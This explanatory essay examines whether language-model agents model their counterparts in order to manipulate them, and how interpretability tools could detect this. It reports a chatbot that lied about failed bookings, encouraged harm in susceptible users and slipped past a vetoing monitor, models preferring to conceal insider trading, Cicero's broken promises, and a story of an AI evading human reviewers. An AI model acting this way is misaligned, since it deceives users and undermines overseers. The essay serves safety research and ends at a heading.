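# How language-model agents represent other agents' goals and manipulation, and whether this can be detected

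## What is the hypothesis, and what would have to be found inside a model to confirm it?

A language-model agent is a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that works towards a goal over several steps by sending messages or using software tools. Much of the work companies give these agents involves dealing with a counterpart, which may be a person or another AI system. The counterpart's decisions often determine whether the agent reaches its goal, so predicting them gives the agent an advantage, as it did for Meta's Cicero in the negotiation game Diplomacy. The kind of prediction that lets an agent explain a bill to a confused customer could also let it exploit the confusion.

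One hypothesis is that some language-model agents have an internal model of what their counterparts want and how to influence them, and that they use it to plan manipulation. Researchers can look for evidence in what agents write and do. They can also look inside the network, as the field of interpretability does. Behaviour is easier to study, but a manipulative sentence may come from a plan or from a sales line the model learned from its training text. Internal evidence can also mislead, because a network can contain a lot of information about a person without using it.

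### Four claims in one

The hypothesis goes back to questions in *200 COP in MI*, a post on open problems by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, from a series that began on 28 December 2022. Nanda asked whether trained agents learn internal representations of goals, how far they form plans internally, and whether they ever simulate other agents. These questions were part of a broader one about how much such agents model their environment and how much they are bundles of learned heuristics. The post concerned reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a reward, and included language models trained with human feedback. Nanda warned that reinforcement learning was outside his expertise. The post's main inspiration was work by Tom McGrath and colleagues, who found many human chess concepts in the network of AlphaZero, a chess program that had learned without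 any human games.

For an agent that deals with people, Nanda's questions become a chain of four claims:

1. The agent encodes what its counterpart wants or believes.
2. It encodes how each possible act would change the counterpart's response.
3. It chooses its act because of these two things.
4. The chosen act is manipulative.

Some of these claims can be true without the others. A language model may encode a writer's mood only because mood helps predict the next word, in which case the first claim would hold without the third. An agent that expects a customer to misread a refund policy, and so explains it in plainer words, satisfies the first three claims and harms nobody. The fourth can hold alone if an agent repeats a high-pressure phrase without estimating anything about the person.

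### The planning rule and a worked example

A planner in the textbook sense would combine the parts of the chain in one calculation. Let w stand for what the counterpart may want, a for an act open to the agent, r for a response that the counterpart may give, and U(r) for the worth of that response to the agent. The agent chooses the act a that maximises:

Σ over w of P(w | history) × [ Σ over r of P(r | a, w) × U(r) ]

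The first claim is that the agent estimates the counterpart's wants from the conversation so far, which is the term P(w | history). The second is that it predicts how likely a counterpart with those wants is to give each response to a given act, which is P(r | a, w). The third is that it chooses the act with the highest total. The fourth claim has no term of its own because the rule doesn't distinguish honest acts from dishonest ones, so the agent chooses a manipulative act whenever that act scores highest.

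In a simple example, a seller earns $1,000 from a sale and nothing otherwise. The seller can stay silent or falsely say that another buyer is coming. If the seller stays silent, any buyer buys with probability 0.4. The false claim raises this to 0.7 if the buyer is hurried and lowers it to 0.3 if not, perhaps because an unhurried buyer resents the pressure. If p is the probability that the buyer is hurried, the claim earns the seller an average of 1,000 × (0.7p + 0.3(1 − p)), or 300 + 400p dollars. Silence earns an average of 400 dollars whatever p is, so the two options break even at p = 0.25.

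| Chance that the buyer is hurried | Silence | False claim to every buyer | False claim to hurried buyers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $400 | $620 | $640 |
| 25% | $400 | $400 | $475 |
| 20% | $400 | $380 | $460 |

A planner that knows only the odds that a buyer is hurried will lie when 80% of buyers are hurried and stay silent when 20% are, while a seller acting from habit makes the false claim to everyone. In the 80% market the two behave identically, and perfect knowledge of each buyer would add only $20 to the $620 they earn. Training an agent on sales in such a market would therefore give it little incentive to learn anything about its buyers.

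Habits can also be conditional. A seller might have learned to make the claim whenever a buyer mentions a deadline. Its behavior then varies with the buyer, much as the planner's does, but it doesn't estimate what the claim will do. To tell the two apart, one has to change the claim's effect while keeping the buyer's hurry the same. For example, if hurried buyers could check the claim, making it might cut their chance of buying to 0.2. With 80% of buyers hurried, the claim would then yield $220. A planner that knew this would stop making the claim, while the seller with the deadline rule would keep lying.

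### Manipulation, persuasion and deception

Whether the seller is manipulating anyone depends on the definition, and published definitions differ. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) sorts the existing notions along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its reward in training. Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. In the paper's account, covertness distinguishes manipulation from persuasion, where people know of the influence and assent to it, and from coercion, where they know of it but do not assent.

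*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), an experimental evaluation by Google DeepMind, draws the boundaries differently. It defines persuasion as any influence that aims to change a belief or behaviour, and manipulation as persuasion that deliberately circumvents or weakens a person's capacity to reason. The opposite of manipulation is rational persuasion, which offers facts and reasons and succeeds only if they survive the person's scrutiny. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) similarly describes manipulation as exploiting vulnerabilities in how people make judgements, often covertly. These accounts differ largely in their labels, and the seller's invented rival buyer is manipulation under all three if the seller means to mislead.

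Both Carroll and colleagues and Akbulut and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation, in which the deceiver deliberately causes a false belief. Manipulation doesn't require falsehood. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, someone who wants to keep another person off a plane talks about real recent crashes. The seller could likewise report truthfully that four people viewed the flat this week, and leave out that none of them made an offer.

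Definitions of manipulation differ most sharply over intent. In the literature that Carroll and colleagues reviewed, Susser and co-authors require intent, Baron requires only that the manipulator intend some aim and be reckless about the means, and Kenton and co-authors, writing on language agents, leave intent out. Carroll and colleagues say that a system has intent if it "can be understood as engaging in a reasoning or planning process" about how its behaviour affects an objective. They note that there is no agreed way to measure such a process, but that a definition without intent also includes manipulative acts that a system stumbles into while trying random actions.

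The problem also arises in law, where *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) uses nearly the same notion of intent to interpret the Act's wording about "purposefully" manipulative techniques. Akbulut and colleagues instead stress the Act's condition that the practice cause, or be likely to cause, significant harm.

Definitions of deception differ in the same way. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) requires that the deceiver intentionally cause the other party's decision, that the other party hold a false belief, and that the deceiver not share it. Its test of intention is counterfactual, and an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome would make it willing to act differently. If the sale were guaranteed, the planning seller would no longer have a reason to lie, but the habitual seller would still lie, so only the planning seller counts as a deceiver.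 *AI Deception* (2025) avoids attributing intention and counts a signal as deceptive if it systematically induces false beliefs that change the receiver's actions in the sender's favour. Both sellers would meet this definition in a market of hurried buyers.

A workable definition of manipulation for studying the hypothesis is influence that works through false belief, pressure or a weakness of judgement, and not by informing the other person's own reasoning. The definition deliberately omits intent, because including it would assume what the experiments are supposed to find. Incentives concern training, and covertness and harm concern the exchange and the person in it. Intent is the only axis that concerns the processing inside the agent, and the first three claims of the chain largely spell it out.

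### Why transcripts leave the question open

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) uses a thought experiment to examine what behaviour can prove. A program flips one coin to decide whether to trade on insider information and a second to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time, it trades and conceals the trade. A researcher who read only those records would think the program was lying, but nothing in the program connects the concealment with anyone's beliefs or with any gain.

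Careful behavioural experiments can do better than this by changing one term of the planning rule at a time. Shkolnikov had two openly available models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, play a trading agent called Alpha that has used a secret merger tip and must report to a manager, Amy. Shkolnikov measured each model's preference from the scores it gave the truthful and false answers before picking one, so that a random pick could not be mistaken for a preference. When the prompt said that Amy did not know of the tip, the preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher for Gemma and 13 points higher for Qwen than when she already knew. A planner would show the same pattern, because a lie is more likely to work on someone who lacks the information. However, the size of the effect depended heavily on how the question was framed. It was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen under positive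 framing, but 8 points for Gemma and 1 for Qwen under negative framing.

The models responded to reward less as a planner would. Shkolnikov gave Alpha the objective of maximising quarterly returns and varied whether concealment preserved or forfeited the gains. A planner with that objective should conceal less when concealment forfeits the gains. The objective raised Gemma's concealment by 12 points when concealment preserved the gains, but still by 3 points when it forfeited them. For Qwen, the increases were 9 and 4 points. Shkolnikov treats this comparison as exploratory because checks on whether the models had registered the payoffs fell below standard. In another experiment, the prompt gave an objective and circumstances that made concealment useful. Spelling out the tactic as well raised the preference for concealment by about 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. Both models responded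 to what the recipient knew, but they were much more willing to conceal when the prompt described the method than when they had to work it out.

Even careful experiments of this kind cannot rule out that the model is responding to the wording of the prompt rather than to what Amy knows, because a prompt that changes what she knows also changes the words the model reads. To find out how the model gets from the prompt to its answer, a researcher has to examine the computation inside the network.

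### Reading and changing activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, often thousands of them, called activations. Each list is a point in a space with one dimension per number, and a direction in that space may correspond to a property of the text, such as its language or its author's mood. A representation is a pattern in the activations that varies with some fact and can be used by later computation. If the seller in the example were a language model that had estimated how much of a hurry the buyer was in, that estimate would have to appear somewhere in the activations before it could affect the reply.

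The simplest tool for finding it is a linear probe, a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a fact from activations. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability for AI safety, give its form as

ŷ = g(W h + b)

where h is the list of activations at one layer, W and b are numbers that the probe learns from labelled examples, and g turns the result into a prediction ŷ. For the seller, the researcher would collect activations from many conversations, label each buyer as hurried or not, and test the probe on conversations it has not seen. High accuracy shows that the information is present in a form that a simple calculation can extract.

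High accuracy may show less than that if the probe is flexible enough to fit almost anything. Barez and colleagues recommend a control devised by Hewitt and Liang, in which the researcher trains the same probe on random labels and subtracts that accuracy from its accuracy on the real labels. A large gap suggests that the activations encode the property, while a small gap means that the probe's own capacity may explain the result. The probe may also be detecting something that merely accompanies hurry, such as the word "today". Low accuracy is only weak evidence that the property is absent, because the network may encode it in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

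Probes cannot show that a network uses the information they find. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) centres its criticism of the method on this limitation and notes that early work largely assumed the network did use it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) also warns that a probe can succeed on activations with no causal connection to the output. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), Sakata, Ito and colleagues used a linear method related to probing to look for facts such as that Tokyo is part of Japan. They then edited the activations along the directions they had found to see whether the model's answer changed to match. For facts about living organisms, the scores for decoding the facts were similar, at 0.90 for Llama 3.2 3B and 0.80 for Qwen3 14B, but the scores for controlling the answers were 0.65 and 0.12.

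Probes can still be useful. A correlation that holds up on new data may be enough for an alarm that flags suspicious conversations, but a claim about planning needs more evidence.

Steering tests for use by changing the activations and watching the behaviour. One common recipe takes the average activations over examples with a property, subtracts the average over examples without it, and adds the difference to the activations while the model runs:

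v = mean(h | hurried buyer) − mean(h | unhurried buyer)

h′ = h + αv

Here α sets the strength of the push. If adding v makes the seller start to claim that another buyer is coming, something along that direction influences the choice. Barez and colleagues count this as evidence of causal influence but not an explanation, because one push may disturb several features at once or produce the behaviour by an unintended route. The minimum control is a comparison with random directions of the same length. In the work by Sakata and colleagues on Llama 3.1 8B, edits along the directions they had found succeeded at a rate of 0.56, compared with 0.0014 for random directions.

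Researchers can also remove information using amnesic probing, which Barez and colleagues describe. This method removes from h the component along a probe's direction and measures what the model can no longer do. If the model performs worse, it was probably relying on that information, provided the removal damaged nothing else. If nothing changes, the result is ambiguous, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere.

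Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. Suppose two conversations are identical except that one buyer's lease ends on Friday and the other's ends next spring. The researcher runs the model on the first, saves the activations at a chosen layer and token, and inserts them at the same place in the second run. If the seller now makes the false claim to the buyer whose lease ends next spring, the copied activations carried information that the model uses. The researcher can copy all the activations at that place, or only the part along a probe's direction, which ties the effect more closely to the property in question. Patching uses activations that the model itself produced, whereas steering may create activations that the model would never produce on its own. The researcher still has to choose where to patch, and a poor choice can miss the effect.

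Unlike the methods so far, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) don't require the researcher to name a property in advance. An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its own input, and a sparse one has to rebuild each list of activations using only a few of a very large set of directions, called features. People or other language models label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most. If a feature labeled "urgency" activates on the buyer's message, that suggests the information is present, though this depends on how good the label is. Researchers can test whether the model uses the information by steering or patching along the feature's direction. Barez and colleagues warn that finding a feature does not establish its causal role, and that failing to find one does not mean that the model lacks the concept.

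The newest tools are activation verbalizers, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained verbalizers to answer free-form questions. In their illustration, a model playing Taboo must lead the user to the word "tree" without saying it. The verbalizer receives the model's activations and names both the goal and the secret word.

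In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two models together at Anthropic, without using questions whose answers are already known. A verbalizer turns activations into text, and a reconstructor has to recover the activations from that text alone. The training minimises the squared distance between the original and reconstructed activations, and the resulting descriptions captured 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations. The descriptions usually got the general theme right but contained many false details. For example, given a text about a royal dynasty, the verbalizer might name a king whom the text never mentions.

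Researchers still disagree about how far to trust such descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that unsupported details increased even as the explanations became better at predicting behaviour, and proposed a different training signal that limits the increase. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reduced the number of false claims through other changes, and reported that long training can hurt performance on some auditing tasks. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the two ways a description can fail. When describing activations from a sentence about the 54th Directors Guild of America Awards, a verbalizer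 may say only that an award ceremony took place, or it may fluently name the wrong host.

A more awkward problem for this hypothesis is what *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls text inversion, in which a verbalizer reconstructs the text the first model was reading and answers from that. If the buyer has written "I need to be out by Friday", the verbalizer can recover the sentence and infer for itself that the buyer is hurried. The selling agent might never have made that inference. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes a related objection, that a text can identify an activation without explaining why the model behaved as it did.

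Verbalizers therefore supply hypotheses about what information is present in a model. To help show that the model uses this information, they must be combined with an intervention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with a rhyming couplet. At the end of the first line, the verbalizer's text indicated that Claude Opus 4.6 was going to use "rabbit" as the rhyme. They rewrote the text to indicate "mouse" instead, turned both versions back into activations and steered the model with the difference. The second line changed as intended about half the time.

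### What each claim would require

To confirm the first claim, a researcher would have to find a pattern inside the model that tracks the buyer's hurry across different wordings, including conversations where the buyer never mentions it and the agent has to infer it from a lease or a train ticket. A probe with proper controls can provide this evidence, but one that works only when the word "urgent" appears is detecting the word rather than the buyer's hurry.

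The second claim is harder to confirm because, before the seller speaks, the network would have to represent the buyer's likely responses to both the false claim and silence, even though only one of them will occur in the conversation. A pattern that appears after the seller makes the false claim could be ordinary next-word prediction, which all language models learn.

Only intervention can establish the third claim, and a change in behaviour is not enough by itself. With the numbers in the example, pushing the agent's representation of the buyer towards "hurried" should make the false claim more common. If the effects are swapped, so that the false claim puts off hurried buyers and persuades the others, and the agent is told this, the same push should make the false claim less common. A direction that merely promotes talk of urgency would make it more common in both cases.

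The fourth claim can be confirmed without finding anything inside the network, at least under the definition given above. An observer can judge whether the act is manipulative from facts about the world, namely whether another buyer exists and what the real buyer knows. An internal pattern that marked an act as manipulative would be useful to anyone building a detector, but the chain of claims can be true without it.

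Negative results would be hard to interpret. An agent with enough practice at selling could learn a single score for the value of each act directly from the conversation, without separately estimating what the buyer wants and how the buyer will respond. Its choices could match the planner's in every market it had trained on. A search inside this agent for a representation of the buyer's hurry could fail even though the agent still lies to the buyers on whom the lie works. Carroll and colleagues raise a similar worry that an AI system's concepts may differ from people's, so that its planning does not look like planning to influence a mind, even if it has that effect.

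## Can an agent manipulate people without representing that it does so?

An agent that had learned only a score for each act could exploit people without having anything a researcher would recognise as a model of them. But a theorem published in 2025 suggests that an agent that can pursue many kinds of goal must have a predictive model of its surroundings, including any people in them. Two cases complicate this. Cicero broke promises to other players although Meta had designed it to state its real plans, and chatbots trained on user ratings learned to exploit the most susceptible users, possibly without planning to.

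### Why a versatile agent needs a predictive model

In 1991 Rodney Brooks proposed that intelligent behaviour can emerge without internal representations, because an agent can react directly to the world, which serves it better than any model would. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent must have a world model if it is good at enough different tasks. The paper treats the environment as a set of states, such as the possible positions in a board game. Each action takes the environment to a new state with some probability, and the paper defines a world model as a set of estimates of these probabilities.

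The agent receives a goal and chooses actions. A goal can be a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences. The theorem assumes that on every goal of this kind the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. A researcher who sees only how the agent acts under different goals can then recover each probability P with an error of at most:

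√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

For an event with a true probability of 0.5 and an agent with δ = 0.2, the error is at most 0.25 if the agent can handle 11-step goals, and at most 0.08 if it can handle 101-step goals.

The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals and seeing which half it pursues. Suppose that pressing a button turns on a light 70% of the time. The agent must press the button ten times, but first it commits to making the light come on either at most k times or more than k times. It succeeds if the option it chose comes true. A competent agent will pick "more than k" for every k up to 6 and "at most k" from 7 upwards, so the value of k at which it switches reveals a probability of about 70%.

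Richens and colleagues also tested a version of the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the recovered models still had a low average error. The error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

Goals that the agent's next action settles are an important exception. Richens and colleagues built an agent that is optimal for all such goals whatever the probabilities are, so the probabilities cannot be inferred from its behaviour. An agent that pursues only immediate results therefore does not need a world model.

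### What the theorem implies about people

If the environment includes people, the outcomes the agent has to predict include their reactions. Suppose an agent could get a person to agree, refuse, leave or come back, on request and in any order. By the theorem, its behaviour would contain accurate estimates of how that person reacts to each thing it might do. This is close to the claim that an agent encodes how its actions would change the other party's response.

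The theorem's assumptions fit real people badly. It assumes that the agent sees the full state of the environment, that the probabilities stay fixed, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. But an agent cannot see a customer's beliefs, and a customer who has caught it lying may never trust it again. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to environments that the agent sees only in part, and shows that less general agents already contain enough information to reconstruct a model. This removes the most obvious obstacle, but a model that predicts what customers will do need not contain a separate estimate of what they believe.

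The theorem may not apply to a narrow agent. A company that trains an agent only to close sales never checks whether it could also make customers refuse or leave, so a good sales record does not show that the agent has the competence the proof assumes. Even a versatile agent can be ignorant of rare reactions. With δ = 0.2 and goals of 101 steps, its probability estimate could be off by about 1.6 percentage points for a reaction whose true probability is only 1%.

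The theorem also doesn't show where the model is, because Richens and colleagues recover it from the agent's choices and not from its activations. They stress that they have not shown that the agent uses it to plan. In principle, a table listing the right action for every goal and situation would satisfy the theorem, and no entry in it would represent a person's reactions. A real network is far too small to hold such a table for a complex environment, so it probably computes its choices from something more compact. An internal model of people is therefore plausible in very capable agents, but not certain.

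### How Cicero chose its moves and its messages

Meta's engineers built a model of other people into Cicero, which plays the board game Diplomacy, so nobody has to search for one. In Diplomacy, seven players each run a European power and compete to capture regions called supply centres. Each turn, the players negotiate privately in pairs and then all submit their moves at once. A player often needs another player's support to advance, but the rules don't require anyone to keep a promise.

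Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, describe a system that joined a planning module to a language model. It worked in five steps:

1. Cicero predicted what every player would do. A network trained on human games estimated each player's likely moves from the board and the conversation, and a planning algorithm called piKL then corrected the estimates for self-interest.
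2. It chose its own move, which was the one with the highest expected value against those predictions, with a small bonus for moves that fitted the conversation.
3. It chose a move to propose to the player it was talking to. The candidates were moves that this player was likely to make or would benefit from, and that a human might plausibly suggest at that point. Cicero took the candidate that was best for itself.
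4. It passed both moves, which Meta called intents, to a language model with 2.7 billion parameters. The language model wrote a message to match.
5. Filters discarded messages that were nonsensical, inconsistent with the intents or strategically poor.

Cicero recalculated the intents every time it sent or received a message, and at the end of the turn it played its latest plan.

The correction in step 1 assumes that each player picks a policy π, meaning a probability for each possible move, that maximises

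U(π) = u(π) − λ × D(π, τ)

Here u(π) is the expected value of policy π to that player, τ is the policy that the network predicted from human games, and D (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far π departs from τ. If λ is large, Cicero predicts that people will do what humans usually did after such a conversation, and if λ is small, it predicts that they will act in their own interest regardless of what they have said. Cicero had to work out what the other players were about to do, but not what they wanted, because the scoring system fixes that.

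In one position, Cicero was playing France and had offered England a truce, and its predictions depended on England's reply. When England agreed to withdraw, Cicero predicted an 85% chance that it would and pulled back its own fleet. When England answered that it could not trust France, Cicero predicted an attack with about 90% probability and attacked first. When England agreed on the condition that Cicero vacate two regions, Cicero kept its armies where they were, because leaving would have made it too vulnerable.

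Cicero played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022 and sent 5,277 messages. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. The league did not tell players that they were facing an AI, and none of their messages during play suggested that they had noticed.

### Did Cicero calculate the effect of its messages?

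Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero modeled conversation only in terms of moves in the current turn. It did not estimate how a message might affect its relationship with a player over the rest of the game. However, one of the filters did estimate what individual messages would do within the turn.

*Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) describes how this filter worked. The language model drafted eight messages. For each draft, Cicero predicted the recipient's moves as though it had already sent the message, and calculated how well its intended move would do against them. If the best and worst drafts' scores differed by enough, Cicero discarded the bottom three and picked at random from the rest. The engineers set the threshold so that this happened about 15% of the time. Experts also compared pairs of messages,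 and in 62% of the comparisons where they had a preference, they preferred the message that Cicero had kept.

So Cicero estimated how a counterpart would respond to a given message, and the estimate affected which message it sent. Brown and colleagues write that "messages affect outcomes only through beliefs". Cicero represented those beliefs only as a prediction of the recipient's moves, with no separate record of what the recipient took to be true. The estimate also played only a small part, because Cicero used it to reject the worst drafts after the language model had written them and did not search for the message with the greatest effect.

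Even this limited filter could make Cicero conceal its plans, although nothing in the filter's calculation represents concealment. Suppose Cicero plans to attack Germany and one of the drafts mentions the attack. Germany would defend itself, Cicero's move would score worse, and the filter would tend to discard that draft. Brown and colleagues say the filter is meant to prevent such leaks. Outright lies had to get past another filter, which discarded messages that made Cicero's planned move look less likely, but in testing it caught only 65% of the messages that contradicted the plan.

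### Sincere messages and broken promises

Meta designed Cicero to be honest in the sense that its messages reflected the move it intended to play when it sent them. The engineers also removed the 5% of turns that looked most deceptive from the training data for the model that linked messages to moves. They found these turns by estimating how likely a player was to soon write a message such as "you lied to me last turn". Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero's dialogue as largely honest and helpful. But Cicero could change its plan after sending a message without telling anyone.

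This made Cicero a test case in an online argument about whether deception requires a part of the network that a researcher could detect. One side held that Cicero never lied about its intentions but still betrayed people when those intentions changed. On this view, a false prediction of one's own future behaviour is enough to mislead someone, so even perfect tools for reading Cicero's internals would have found no deception.

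The other side replied that researchers don't need to find a deception module. They argued that a competent planner must have considered betrayal, so a researcher who could read the values it assigned to its options would see how close it was to attacking on a given turn. They also doubted that the planner considered what effect its messages would have, and compared the language model to a press secretary who hears only the current plan.

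Cicero's published design supports parts of both positions. Its planner compared moves by expected value, so a researcher could have read from it how attractive an attack was. The comparison with a press secretary fits the language model but leaves out the filter that scored messages by their effect. The idea of a false self-prediction, however, is almost literally accurate. Cicero's intents also covered moves up to the next movement turn, and to save time it took these later moves from a network that imitated human players, not from its planner. When Cicero discussed the following turn, it was describing what a person in its position would probably do, and the planner could then choose something else.

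*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) measured how often this kind of thing happened in 24 games. Each game had two to four human players, who knew that a bot was playing, and Cicero filled the remaining seats. Cicero won 20 of the games. The human players entered their planned moves before negotiating, and marked each message they sent or received as truthful or a lie. A program translated messages into moves and counted a broken commitment when a promised move was missing from the sender's final orders. It counted a successful persuasion when the recipient adopted a suggested move that had not been in their original plan.

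| Sender and recipient | Messages with a broken commitment | Success rate of persuasion attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Human to human | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| Human to Cicero | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Cicero to human | 0.76% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 0.57% | 7.0% |

Cicero broke fewer commitments than people did and persuaded them about half as often as they persuaded each other. The commitment figures are rough because only about half of the messages flagged by the detection program contained a broken commitment. The program also missed vaguer betrayals, such as agreeing to an alliance and then ignoring it. People still suspected Cicero of lying in 14.4% of its messages, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. They were generally poor at spotting lies, and correctly identified only five in the 2,276 messages they sent to one another.

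Wongkamjan and colleagues also tested how much Cicero's success depended on talking. In 180 games between copies of Cicero, three of the seven players could send messages and four stayed silent. Depending on the game, the three could use ordinary language, send only messages about moves, or send random messages taken from old games. The best kind of message added 0.2 supply centres compared with random messages (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9), while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. Cicero's strength therefore seems to have come mainly from its tactics, although games against copies of itself cannot show how much its messages influenced people.

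Cicero explicitly modeled the other players and used that model to choose what to say, but it was still less persuasive than the people it beat.

### Must deception have a representation of its own?

The online argument raises a problem that goes beyond Cicero. *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector*, an essay on interpretability, distinguishes describing a system with words such as "believes" and "intends" from describing the steps of its computation. Sometimes the two descriptions match. For example, researchers have found a direction in the activations of language models that reliably triggers a refusal, so "the model has decided to refuse" corresponds to something they can measure. Deception may have no such counterpart, because it could be spread over several simpler states, or the network could produce it through different computations depending on the wording.

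The hardest possibility in the essay is tacit representation, where a system acts on something it doesn't store anywhere. A chess program that searches through possible continuations represents, in a sense, that one move is better than another, but this information lies in the search as a whole, not in any single variable. The essay even suggests that looking for a mechanism that corresponds to an intention might be a category mistake.

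That claim seems too strong. The program does compute which move is better, even if the computation has no short description, and a researcher who understood the search could follow it. The essay's practical advice is more modest. It suggests looking for the abilities that strategic deception needs, such as modelling what another person thinks and what they will think in response to an action. These abilities are largely the same as the parts of the planning rule, and a researcher can look for each one without first finding deception itself.

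*Deep Deceptiveness*, a 2023 essay, supports the objection with a different argument. It argues that an AI deceives its operators because deceiving them would in fact serve its goals, and that any system good at exploiting useful facts will tend to exploit this one. In an invented story, engineers have trained an AI to shut down thoughts about deception. The AI sends experiments to a biology laboratory and notices that long instructions cause delays. The delays occur because people review the instructions, but the AI's training blocks that line of thought. The AI then applies a general problem-solving habit and translates the situation into an abstract graph, where the trained-in block does not operate. This leads it to a solution, which is to wait for a particular weekday and send a dozen or so smaller requests first. The AI has learned to evade its reviewers through steps that each look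 harmless.

If the story is realistic, it is a problem for anyone who wants to train an AI to avoid deceptive thoughts or to build a detector for them. It is less of a problem for the hypothesis that agents model their counterparts, because the graph in the story has a node for each operator and weights for how carefully each one checks the AI's work. This model of the operators still guides the plan, but a probe trained on ordinary conversations would probably miss it because it is in a different format.

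How much this matters also depends on what one wants to detect. Thormann (2026) objects that purely behavioural definitions of deception cover comparatively simple and less dangerous cases, and fail to pick out strategic deception. For example, a player who relied on one of Cicero's broken promises was misled whether or not Cicero had planned to break it, but an agent that makes promises in order to break them is more dangerous than one whose plans change.

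### Manipulation learned from user ratings

Cicero's designers chose what it would calculate, but most language-model agents learn what to calculate through training, which may reward manipulation without anyone intending it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small open model, Llama 3 8B, to earn a thumbs-up from users. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. In each round, the model produced varied replies, and an update made well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely.

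The model learned different tactics in different settings. When a ticket-booking tool failed, users disliked hearing about the error and couldn't see it for themselves. The model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip. When users were considering something harmful, such as trying a drug for the first time, and rated conversations by how much they enjoyed them, the model learned to leave out the risks. In a therapy setting, where users wanted approval for things like violence or drug use, it learned to encourage them. Williams and colleagues saw similar changes in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

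They then made most of the therapy users resistant, so that these users did not reward harmful encouragement. Resistant users' descriptions suggested that they were independent and made their own decisions, while susceptible users' descriptions suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and to treat the others properly. At that proportion, its scores on standard tests of flattery and toxicity did not differ from the original model's.

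The training never required the model to predict anyone's reaction, even though identifying the people on whom a tactic works and using it only on them looks like a strategy. In the therapy setting, each conversation consisted of a single reply followed by a rating, so the model's goal was immediate. Richens and colleagues showed that an agent can pursue this kind of goal perfectly without a world model. The model needed only to learn that encouragement goes with one sort of description and caution with the other. Williams and colleagues compare the result to a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that a particular cue sets off. They also found that the targeting still appeared when the model was not told that susceptible users were gullible, which fits a learned response to cues.

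The main evidence that the model planned its manipulation is what it wrote when researchers gave it a private space to reason before replying. They tested a model for which 10% of the therapy users had been susceptible. Its reasoning nearly always justified the harmful reply as good for the user, and quite often showed a willingness to manipulate or deceive the user for the user's own benefit. In rare cases it openly stated a harmful motive. However, the model had not used this reasoning during training, and it sometimes misread the user's situation to reach the rewarded answer. Williams and colleagues call this motivated reasoning and draw no firm conclusion about how the model chose its replies.

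A model like Llama 3 has also learned from text how people react to what others tell them. It may well have predicted that a dependent user would welcome encouragement, even though the ratings did not require it to. As with the seller, the test is to change the user's reaction while keeping the cue the same.

Training can also produce what looks like cunning. Williams and colleagues had a separate language model veto harmful conversations before the chatbot could learn from them. In the booking task, this stopped the chatbot from learning to lie about failed bookings. It learned instead to steer users away from booking at all, a subtler tactic that the vetoing model often let through. The chatbot did not need to understand what the vetoing model was looking for, as a person making that switch would have, because the training process tried out many replies and kept those that earned good ratings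 and passed the check. The search for a tactic that worked could have happened entirely during training, leaving a network that follows the resulting rule without representing the user's reaction or the vetoing model.

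## Do language models represent what someone else believes?

A lie about a rival buyer works only if the real buyer doesn't know the rival is invented. To plan the lie, the seller would have to distinguish what is true from what the buyer believes. Psychologists test children for this ability with the false-belief task, and researchers have adapted the task to study the internals of language models. They have found activations that track what a character in a story believes, and have traced much of the mechanism by which a model retrieves that belief when asked. But in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) found that part of this mechanism works in much the same way for outdated photographs and copied lists in computer code. Finding that part in a model therefore does not show that the model is reasoning about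 a mind.

### The false-belief task

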